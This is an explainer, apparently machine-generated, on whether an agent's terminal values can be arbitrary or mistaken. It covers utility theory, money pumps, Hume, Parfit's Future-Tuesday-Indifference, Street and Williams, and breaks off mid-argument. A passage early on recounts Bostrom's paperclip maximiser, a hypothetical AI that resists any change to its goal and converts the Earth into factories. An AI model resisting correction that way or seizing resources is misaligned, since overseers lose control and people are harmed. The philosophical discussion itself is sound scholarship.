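# Can an Agent's Ultimate Values Be Arbitrary, and Can the Agent Be Mistaken About Them?

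## What is a terminal value, and how could one be arbitrary or mistaken?

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, which includes people and perhaps some animals and machines. Its terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such values can be rational or irrational. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, ask whether the norms of practical reasoning let people criticise their ends or only their choice of means. People who study self-knowledge ask whether an agent can be wrong about what its own ends are. Both questions became relevant to artificial intelligence when writers in that field began to ask what a very capable machine might want, and what would follow if it could reshape a planet, or much more, to get it.

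A woman whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her sister penicillin, and she also wants her sister to live. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that English uses the same verb for both. Wanting to give the drug is an instrumental value because it depends entirely on her belief that penicillin cures pneumonia. If she came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, she would fight to keep it away from her sister. Wanting her sister to live is a terminal value because it does not depend on any further good that her sister's survival might bring.

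People want many things both for their own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. It also distinguishes means from instances. If someone wants to be civil and therefore refrains from yelling at a drunk under the window, the restraint is itself civil behaviour, rather than a means to civility later. Some agents' values may not divide neatly into ends and means. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on a site for AI safety research, warns that the concept does not usefully apply to all AI systems and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things.

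One sister can value the other's life for its own sake and still withhold the drug, with grief, if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky explains this by attaching value to complete outcomes. "She recovers and the Earth survives" is one outcome and "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is another, and the agent can rank the second very low without treating her sister's life as a mere means. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, works with outcomes of this kind.

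### Writing values down as a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the action with the higher expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky assigns 1 to the sister's survival and 0 to her death, and supposes that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3, so the agent gives her the drug.

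Why should anyone's preferences fit such a scheme? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s with a theorem about preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. It rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
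- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A over B over C, there is some lottery between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

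Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant and adding another constant to each gives a function that represents the same preferences.

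Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Since the agent finds B just as good, u(B) = 0.4. If we replace u with 10 + 5u, A becomes 15, B becomes 12 and C becomes 10. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12, which again matches B. An even chance of A or C beats B on both scales, by 0.5 to 0.4 on the first and by 12.5 to 12 on the second.

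The zero for C therefore does not mean that C is worthless to the agent. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, in a similar example with three holiday destinations, that two people could have all the same preferences, including those over lotteries, even if one finds the options range from hellish to wonderful and the other finds them all rather bad. Utility in this sense is also not happiness or welfare. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists confusing them among the common abuses of the theorem.

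The axioms have critics. One argument for Transitivity is the "money pump": an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it started with and less money. Independence is harder to defend, because many sensible people violate it. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like the following, in which one of a hundred tickets is drawn. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although the change affects both options equally. No utility function over sums of money represents that pair of choices. Some decision theorists respond by redescribing the outcomes, since winning nothing after passing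 up a certainty may be worse than simply winning nothing. Taken at face value, though, the case suggests that many people do not have a utility function in the strict sense.

Even where a utility function exists, it summarises an agent's preferences and need not be a component inside the agent. An agent might choose by habit or rule of thumb, never computing an expected value, and still choose in a pattern that some utility function fits. According to Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as mere representations of preference. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the psychological reading for economics too, comparing mental states to electrons, which physicists take to exist although nobody observes them directly. The theorem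 is compatible with either view. The choice between them matters for whether an agent can misdescribe its own values, because on the economists' reading there may be nothing to describe beyond the pattern of preference.

The axioms also don't restrict what the preferences are about. In the example, A could be a cure for malaria or a warehouse full of paperclips, and the arithmetic would be the same.

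### Four senses of "arbitrary"

Making paperclips is the stock example of a strange terminal value. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The Alignment Forum wiki traces the idea to a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. According to the wiki, many readers take it to show that people might give a machine the wrong goal, but Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind a machine whose internal processes settle on a goal that nobody gave it.

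Bostrom calls the paperclip goal "completely arbitrary". A person who says this could mean any of four things:

- Any value is possible for some agent, this one included.
- Reason rules out no value, so an agent can hold this one without being irrational.
- Values have accidental origins, such as a programmer's slip or a quirk of training.
- Nothing makes a value correct, so paperclips are no worse an end than happiness.

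Each of these claims needs its own argument, though people often move from one to another. The claim about possibility concerns what kinds of agent could exist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends a version of it called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal value. He grants some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. The claim that reason rules out no value is about normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action whether or not they motivate anyone. It also concerns whether an agent that ignored such reasons would be at fault.

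Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how any value could be possible even if reason rules some out. Parfit imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Such a man seems conceivable. On any given Monday his preferences could even satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that gives future Tuesday pains a weight of zero. Yet Parfit argued that his preference is irrational, and it is hard to see how the man could defend it, since the name of the day makes no difference to how much the pain will hurt. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right, and needs only the claim that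 the man could be excellent at prediction and planning. If Parfit is right, the man's preference is arbitrary in the sense that some agent could have it, but it is also irrational.

The fact that someone acquired a value by accident does not show that the value is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire mentions a man called Ben who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win, and wants this for its own sake. He was not born with this desire, and he would presumably support another team if he had grown up elsewhere. That is a fair reason for Ben not to think his team is objectively special. But people also come to believe true things through accidents of schooling, and someone who came to care about strangers by luck may still be caring about the right thing.

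If nothing makes a value correct, it does not follow that every value is possible. Biology or engineering could lead every mind in a universe to want much the same things, even if no values were correct.

### Three senses of "mistaken"

Calling a value mistaken can seem odd, because a desire cannot be false in the way a belief can. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have contrasted the two by their "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, and it is at fault when it doesn't. A desire is more like an order, so if someone wants tea and has none, the remedy is to make some. Something can still go wrong in three ways.

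An agent can misdescribe what moves it. Its self-ascription, meaning its statement or belief about what it values, is an ordinary claim about a mind and can be false. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone whose wish for a new inkstand causes a clumsy movement that breaks the old one. The wish never enters the person's thoughts, so they would sincerely report an accident. More commonly, people lose track of which of their wants are ends. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime, and who needs a moment to see that reducing crime is itself a means, valuable because of human lives and happiness. He thinks that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through an error-prone search. Bostrom's 2003 paper raises the further possibility that a human being, with many competing drives and ideals, might have no top goal at all. In that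 case, someone who names one is mistaken in thinking they have one.

An agent can also describe its values accurately but hold them because of an error. This is common with instrumental values, and better information corrects it. The sister who learns that penicillin is harmful stops wanting to give it. Terminal values are less straightforward. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to honour an ancestor who freed a village, but the ancestor never existed. His devotion rests on a false belief, but the mistake is not about how to achieve some further goal. Other values depend on no particular false belief but would fade if the agent thought about them longer or more clearly. Philosophers who take this kind of error seriously often compare an agent's present values with its idealised values, which are those it would hold after better information and reflection.

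Finally, an agent's values could be wrong by a standard independent of the agent. A paperclip maximiser might know exactly what it wants, hold no false beliefs, and want paperclips just as firmly after a million years of reflection. If its goal is still a mistake, it must be one by a standard that doesn't depend on the machine's own beliefs and wants. Whether any such standard exists is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

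### The positions in metaethics, and Hume on motivation

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or right independently of what anyone wants or thinks. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, splits it into two claims, that people who make moral judgments purport to report facts and that there are such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) adds that only some accounts also require independence from human thought. That requirement matters here because without it, moral facts might depend on the same wants we would use them to judge.

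Anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. Some anti-realists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies as noncognitivists, think that moral claims do not report facts. Others think that the claims are meant to report facts but that none of them is true. Anti-realists give up the independent standard, but they can still call a value mistaken when the agent has misdescribed it or when it rests on a false belief.

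Constructivism is the view that what an agent has reason to do follows from what it already values, once it has made those values coherent. In the Kantian version, which Wallace and Kiesewetter describe, certain principles bind every rational agent because acting at all involves a commitment to them. Constructivists therefore reject independent normative facts but still allow that agents can be mistaken, though they disagree about how much error is possible. If the Kantians are right, the paperclip maximiser might be violating rational principles whatever it wants, but if coherence is the only test, a maximiser with coherent values is not mistaken.

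According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Two agents could therefore agree on every fact and still act differently because they want different things. The theory does not cover what agents ought to do, so a moral realist can accept it and add that a paperclip maximiser might know its goal to be worthless and keep making paperclips anyway. Some opponents of the theory hold that judging something good can move a person without any prior desire. If they are right, an agent that came to know the moral facts could acquire a motive to act on them, whatever it had wanted before.

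## Does rationality limit what an agent may want for its own sake?

Hume went further than the Humean theory of motivation. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger a little unease, and of preferring his own lesser good to one he admits is greater. On this view, callous, self-destructive and imprudent people may all be reasoning without error.

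Hume's argument starts from the idea that reason deals only in truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world as being a certain way, but passions, his word for both desires and emotions, represent nothing. He wrote that his anger no more referred to anything else than did his being thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". That comparison looks wrong, since a desire is always a desire for something, but later Humeans can drop it and appeal instead to the different directions of fit of belief and desire.

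Hume allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable in two cases. In one, the passion depends on believing in something that does not exist, as when a man fears a burglar but the noise he heard was the cat. Devotion to an ancestor who never lived is unreasonable in this way. In the other, someone is wrong about causes and effects and so chooses a means that will not achieve the end, as the sister would if she gave penicillin without knowing that it was harmful. Even then, Hume added, the judgment is strictly speaking what is unreasonable, not the passion. He thought the passion ends as soon as the person sees the mistake.

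In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith explains that, on Hume's view, an instrumental desire consists of a terminal desire and a belief about what would satisfy it. Reasons can support the belief, and through it the instrumental desire. A terminal desire contains no belief, so it has nothing for a reason to support. Hume therefore thought that "reasonable" and "unreasonable" do not apply to terminal values at all.

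Hume could still explain why most people recoil from a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. The *Treatise* attributes much of what people call reason to calm passions, such as kindness to children and a general wish for good, which guide conduct with little felt emotion. The man lacks feelings that nearly everyone else has, which makes him monstrous but does not show that he has made a mistake.

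### The money pump

Hume's followers disagree about whether anything else can go wrong with preferences. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls a Humean "extreme" if she thinks that rationality puts no limits on preferences. A "moderate" Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks that some preferences cannot rationally be held together. On her view, preferences about means must fit preferences about ends, and preferences in general must be consistent, for instance by being transitive. The axioms behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are consistency requirements of this kind. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, therefore treats decision theory, when it tells people how to choose, as a formal version of moderate Humeanism.

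The usual practical argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He would pay $10 to exchange any of these for one he prefers to it. He begins with $100 and a mountaineering trip. A travel agent lets him switch to Rome for $10, then cancel Rome and stay at home for $10, then go mountaineering after all for another $10. He now has the trip he started with and $70. His preferences have not changed, so the travel agent can begin again, and after nine swaps in total Maurice has the same trip and $10.

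Maurice would avoid this if he could foresee the later swaps. After swapping mountaineering for Rome, he would know that any further swap would lead him back to mountaineering with less money. He prefers Rome to that, so he would stop there, having paid $10 for a trip he likes better than the one he had.

Other money pumps work against agents who plan ahead, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops several. In one, Maurice has nothing booked. The travel agent is about to offer him a free trip to Rome and, if he declines, a free mountaineering trip. Before either offer, Maurice can pay $10 to make the travel agent go away. Reasoning backwards, he sees that he would accept the mountaineering trip, because he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Declining Rome would therefore lead to mountaineering, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he would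 accept Rome. But he would rather be at home and $10 poorer than in Rome, so he pays, although he could have stayed at home for free by declining both trips.

Some decision theorists think that a rational agent in Maurice's position can resolve in advance to say no twice and keep to that plan. But when the mountaineering offer arrived, Maurice would have to refuse it even though he preferred at that moment to accept, and defenders of the money-pump argument doubt that a rational person would do so without some further reason.

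Even if money pumps show that cyclic preferences are irrational, they don't rule out any single terminal value. An agent that ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips in them doesn't have cyclic preferences, because numerical order has no cycles. Neither does someone who ranks every outcome in which his finger is unhurt above every outcome in which it is scratched.

### How finely may an agent describe its options?

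Maurice can also explain his preferences. As Filipović retells the story, cities bore him, so he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he prefers Rome to climbing. But he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, whereas turning it down for Rome seems cultured. "Staying at home" therefore covers two outcomes that he values differently. Once they are separated, his ranking has no cycle. From best to worst, it is: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward.

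The new description also changes how his dealings with the travel agent look. Once someone has offered him mountaineering, he can no longer stay at home without feeling cowardly, so paying $10 to avoid the offer gets him something he wants, much as a dieter might cross the road to avoid a bakery.

Redescription is often the right response. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest choosing a dessert and leaving the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Nobody would call her irrational, since taking the last big apple is rude when the alternative is a small apple but not when it is an orange.

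But anyone can make the same move. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The first then ranks above B, B above C, and C above the second, without a cycle. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes the thought of buying it when the alternative is Renault. Splitting "Fiat" in two makes his preferences transitive as well. If any split is allowed, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice.

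Broome proposed two ways to stop this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in some way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when no such difference exists. Either rule resolves Herb's case, since Fiat shares earn the same return whatever else was on offer. But either rule also forbids Herb a certain preference, however well it fits his others, and no Humean can accept that. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or give up Humeanism.

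Humeans have tried to find a restriction that depends only on what the agent cares about. In 1996, James Dreier suggested asking Maurice whether he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, even though he could never actually choose between the two. If he prefers staying at home, he does care about what he is turning down, and his choices are rational. If he has just failed to notice the cycle, or does not care how the options are related, his choices are not rational.

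Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would ever prefer staying at home to mountaineering. She therefore fails Dreier's test, although her choices make as much sense as Maurice's.

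Mamou answers that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and that some other theory must determine whether a given description does so. A description of Maurice's options must mention cowardice because he cares about it. If Herb cares only about returns, then an accurate description of his options mentions only returns, and his preferences are cyclic. He is then irrational by his own standard, and showing this requires no claim about what is worth caring about.

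Filipović thinks that every proposal of this kind is either too permissive or unjustified. Mamou's proposal does seem permissive. If Herb cared about the pairings for their own sake, as well as about money, it would no longer count him as irrational. Filipović's objection to Broome's rules comes from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home after turning down mountaineering because he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly. To decide whether feeling silly justifies treating this as a different outcome from staying at home without having turned down mountaineering, we must already know whether it is rational to prefer one to the other, which the rule was supposed to settle. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity holds only in some domains, so that it might apply to an investor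 but not to a man choosing a holiday.

A Humean can accept that the revised Herb has a strange terminal value, since Hume never denied that people might have those. But she must now know what someone cares about before she can call their pattern of choices irrational. To criticise what they care about, she would need a claim like Broome's, that some differences between outcomes cannot justify a preference. Parfit made such a claim about days of the week.

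### Parfit's case against Hume

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thinks Hume was wrong to start by assuming that reasons bear only on beliefs. He holds that there are also reasons for acting, and that these are seldom desires. For example, someone's reason for reading a book may be that it is witty, and their reason for helping a person in trouble may be that the person needs help. In each case the reason is what makes the aim worth desiring. Parfit infers that a desire based on no false belief can still be irrational if its object is in no respect worth desiring or is worth avoiding. He uses "irrational" broadly to mean open to rational criticism, which he treats as a matter of degree.

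His standard permits a great deal. He loves cold showers, which others hate, and he thinks neither attitude can be irrational. He thinks the same of the strong dislike many people have for the sound of squeaking chalk. He borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the example of a man who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". He even defends couples who supposedly leap off a precipice at the height of ecstasy, since they might reasonably want to avoid its slow fading.

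Parfit argues that preferences are most plausibly open to rational criticism when they are about which pains and pleasures people want for themselves. Someone who prefers the worse of two pains may have a defence, such as wanting to do penance, toughen himself or gain wisdom. Parfit describes a man who has no such defence. This man has what Parfit calls Future-Tuesday-Indifference, meaning that he doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, and he attaches no religious or other meaning to the day. Parfit argues that it is irrational for him to prefer a worse pain on a Tuesday to a milder pain on any other day, because the date gives him no reason to do so.

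Because nobody is like this, Parfit adds cases closer to ordinary life. Many people care less about pain the further away it is in time. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Many people also care more about their own community than about strangers. Parfit imagines someone who gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away.

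All three characters draw a line at a place where nothing relevant changes. Parfit objects to that line, not to how much they care overall. He says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, and that someone who cares more about his own community isn't irrational either. Oddly, this means that the man who helps everyone within a mile can be accused of irrationality when a complete egoist perhaps cannot.

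### Must everyone care about future agony?

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit aimed a related argument at subjectivism, the view that an agent's normative reasons all depend in the end on what the agent favours. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument, which he takes to be Parfit's favourite:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism were true, someone could lack any such reason.
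3. Subjectivism is therefore false.

In support of the second premise, Parfit imagines a person who knows that agony is coming and who, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire to avoid it. One might object that this is impossible, because a state is agony only if the person in it badly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees that agony depends on such a reaction. He holds that a sensation is neither good nor bad in itself, but that having a sensation one intensely dislikes is bad. However, nobody can dislike a sensation before having it, so the person may have no desire today to avoid agony that they will want to stop when it comes. Subjectivists, as Parfit defines them, derive reasons only from present desires, including those the agent would have after informed deliberation.

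Michael Smith tried to answer this by appealing to coherence. Someone who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays has less unified desires than someone who cares about all future pain, so ideal deliberation would remove the exception. Parfit replies, in an argument resembling Broome's about outcomes, that we can call the exception arbitrary only if we hold that a pain's date gives us no reason to care about it less, while its being milder does. Those are claims about what is worth caring about, and a subjectivist has given up such claims. A more unified set of desires may also be no improvement. Hauke points out in *Against Subjectivism* that the person could remove the exception by ceasing to care about any future pain, which would make them more consistent but not more rational.

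Sobel has a better answer for the subjectivist. He proposes the principle that if an agent will later have a reason to get something, the agent now has a reason to help bring that about. On Tuesday, Parfit's man will have a reason to escape his agony, because he will hate it. He therefore has a reason on Monday to avoid it, whatever he feels that day. The principle only requires an agent to take account now of what it will want later, without specifying what is worth wanting.

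Parfit could object that this principle binds people who do not care about it, so it seems to give them the kind of reason subjectivists reject. Sobel replies that every subjectivist needs some principle like that, since the rule that an agent's concerns give it reasons applies whether or not the agent approves of it. If Parfit still refuses to call the resulting view subjectivism, Sobel is willing to give up the label, since all reasons would still come from concerns that nobody had a reason to have.

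This seems to answer Parfit's example, with a fairly small drawback. If someone expects to become vicious and want to torture people, it is hard to believe that this future desire gives him a reason to prepare for it today. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. Any limit on which future concerns count would have to avoid judging them by their content, or Parfit's objection would return.

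Smith also argues that, although everyone may well have a reason to want to avoid agony, this does not support Parfit's view that reasons are basic facts that nobody can define in other terms. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, he suggests that a reason for a desire is simply evidence that the thing desired is desirable, just as a reason for a belief is evidence that the belief is true. If he is right, people can accept Parfit's first premise without his whole theory, but they would still have to explain what makes something desirable and whether that depends on anyone's wants.

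### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues, by contrast, that the man need not be making a mistake. Street is a Humean constructivist, so she tests a value only by whether it coheres with the agent's other values. She also has an evolutionary argument against realism, but her treatment of the Tuesday case depends on the details of the man's psychology.

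Chappell (2009), in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes two ways Street fills in the details of the case. In one, which we can call the midnight version, the man's attitude changes when Tuesday begins. On Monday he happily books an agonising operation for the next day, and after midnight he is desperate to cancel it. His Monday self tries to make the booking irreversible, and his Tuesday self tries to undo it. It is almost as if another person took over his body once a week, so we might worry less about whether he is irrational than about whether his Monday self is wronging someone.

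*Reasons and Persons* fits the midnight version, because Parfit says that on each Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. A hospital could also profit from such a man. On Monday he would pay $10 to move a mild operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even though it will be agonising then. Early on Tuesday he would pay another $10 to move it back, which leaves him with the original operation and $20 less. A moderate Humean can therefore criticise him without saying anything about whether dates matter, but only if she applies consistency across time and not just to preferences held at the same moment.

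In the calm version, the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, has the same attitude to Tuesday pain every day. When Tuesday comes he still does not care about his pain and never regrets booking an operation for that day, so nobody could charge him twice for moving it. Through some quirk of evolution, he becomes detached from pain at regular intervals that happen to coincide with Tuesdays. He feels the sensation but meets it calmly, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of burning coals. Once we picture his Tuesdays in this detail, he no longer seems to be choosing something terrible for no reason, because he barely suffers.

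Suppose that the Roman emperor Caligula values torturing people for fun and that all his other values fit with this one. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, reports that, on Street's view, such a Caligula is entirely possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture. Most people have no such reasons because of the contingent fact that human beings start out with similar values. Street can still say that the rest of us have every reason to stop him, because our reasons come from our own values, but she cannot say that he has overlooked a reason not to torture.

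Street derives the demand for coherence from what it takes to make a normative judgment, so she can condemn incoherence without a rule that binds people from outside. According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, she thinks that anyone who judges that they must get to Rome immediately has also judged, perhaps without knowing it, that they have a reason to take the plane if that is the only way. Someone who consciously denied having any reason to take the necessary means would not really be making the original judgment. The article's main objection is that, on this view, a diner who judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup, has made no genuine judgment about either. She then seems to have no reason to eat either one, though both would make a good lunch.

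### The same pain on a different day

Chappell thinks that Indy seems sane because he is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that his pain had stopped bothering him. His experience is different on Tuesdays, so his preferences may depend on that difference and not on the date. If so, he schedules operations for Tuesdays to avoid suffering, which is an ordinary aim, even though his nervous system is unusual.

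To isolate the date, Chappell describes a third man, whose psychology is the same all week and whose preference is about Tuesday as such. If this man wrongly believed that a Tuesday was some other day, pain would feel as agonising to him as ever. Chappell then offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering. It may also make him think that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
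- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

Suppose Indy must choose between intense suffering on a future Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks Tuesday. If Indy does this, he is choosing the worse suffering because of a date, and he loses the calm that made him seem reasonable. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on future Tuesdays after all, so he was never an example of what Parfit described.

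The test shows that Indy's good sense came from his lack of suffering. It does not show that the man who picks Tuesday is irrational, because Chappell relies on intuition for that claim. Street can reply that the man is as coherent as before and that we find him harder to sympathise with. She has already accepted Caligula, so she has little reason to object to a man who harms only himself.

Subjectivists can use Sobel's principle to side with Chappell. While the machine is running, the man will intensely dislike what he feels. He will be wrong about the date but not about what the sensation is like, and Sobel thinks an attitude carries most authority when it is well informed about its own object. The man will therefore have a reason to want the suffering to stop, which gives him a reason to avoid it when he makes his choice. Street could answer that he would not mind the sensation if he knew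 what day it was, so his dislike depends on a mistake. Sobel and Street disagree about which information an attitude needs before it can give anyone a reason, and the Tuesday case cannot settle that disagreement.

### What each side must accept

For Street, and for any Humean who rejects a principle like Sobel's, the man who picks Tuesday and the coherent Caligula have made no error. Many people find that hard to believe. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017), Hopster gives the example of someone who values torturing the innocent, whom he expects most people to call objectively wicked. But he argues that ordinary opinion is less uniformly realist than philosophers assume. He cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, who asked people to sort issues into moral and other kinds. Researchers in experiments of this sort typically also ask whether, when two people disagree, at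 least one must be mistaken, and they count a yes as treating the matter as objective. Most participants in the 2013 study classed early abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%.

Hopster suggests that constructivists can account for such differences by treating a moral judgment as objective when it holds from every standpoint, not just one's own. That may make Street's view easier to accept on disputed questions. It helps less with Caligula, because torture for fun presumably belongs with the bank robbery or is an even clearer case, and Street says there are possible standpoints from which it is justified.

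Kantian constructivists would avoid this cost by showing that Caligula is incoherent after all. In Christine Korsgaard's version, as Guardo describes it, certain moral judgments are true from every possible point of view. Defending this requires deriving morality from premises that every agent must accept, however odd its other values, so a single coherent Caligula would show that the derivation fails.

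Parfit has to accept that an agent can be fully informed, consistent and content on reflection, and still fail to respond to a reason. He has no argument that is guaranteed to persuade such an agent, because any argument would have to start from something the agent already accepts. He can answer that the same is true of reasons for belief, since no argument will persuade a person who gives no weight to evidence. But he also needs to explain which differences matter. Most people agree that it is irrational to be indifferent to future pain just because it will occur on a Tuesday, but they agree much less about whether it is irrational to care less about the distant future, or to care more about one's own community. Appealing to what is obvious will not help him much in those cases.

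Even if Parfit is right, the limit he defends is narrow. *Reasons and Persons* leaves open whether rationality requires anyone to care about other people's needs, and the agony argument concerns an agent's own future agony. A paperclip maximiser that could not suffer would have no agony of its own to disregard, and it need not draw arbitrary lines between paperclips.

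## Could reasoning bring every agent to the same values?

Parfit thought that a fully informed and consistent agent could still fail to respond to a reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that such an agent would have that reason at all. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that what people have reason to do depends on what they could come to want by reasoning from what already moves them. If he is right, agents who start with different motives may reason perfectly and still never agree.

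### Williams on internal reasons

Williams distinguishes two interpretations of claims like "she has a reason to do this". On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the action would serve one of her motives, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams calls everything that can motivate a person their "subjective motivational set". It includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to judge things in certain ways, and none of these need be selfish.

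On the simplest internal theory, people have a reason to do whatever they believe will satisfy something in this set. Williams rejects that theory because beliefs can be false. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks a bottle holds gin, when it holds petrol. His belief explains why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, and given that belief he acts rationally. But Williams says he has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some fact or of one of their own motives.

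The conclusion that matters is therefore the one someone would reach by a sound deliberative route, meaning good reasoning that starts from their motivational set and relies on no false beliefs. This reasoning includes much more than finding means to ends. People may work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle what would make an evening entertaining. They may also vividly imagine what a plan would involve, and so lose their desire for it or form a new desire. Williams accepts that this makes the limits of deliberation vague, since he sees no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion.

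His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army for the sake of family pride. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose no sound deliberation from his present motives would lead him to enlist. His family would still say there is a reason for him to enlist, and they must mean it in the external sense.

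Williams argues that it is hard to see what that sense could be:

1. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. The bare fact that Owen had an external reason to enlist could not explain his enlisting, because that fact was supposed to hold even while he had no motive to enlist.
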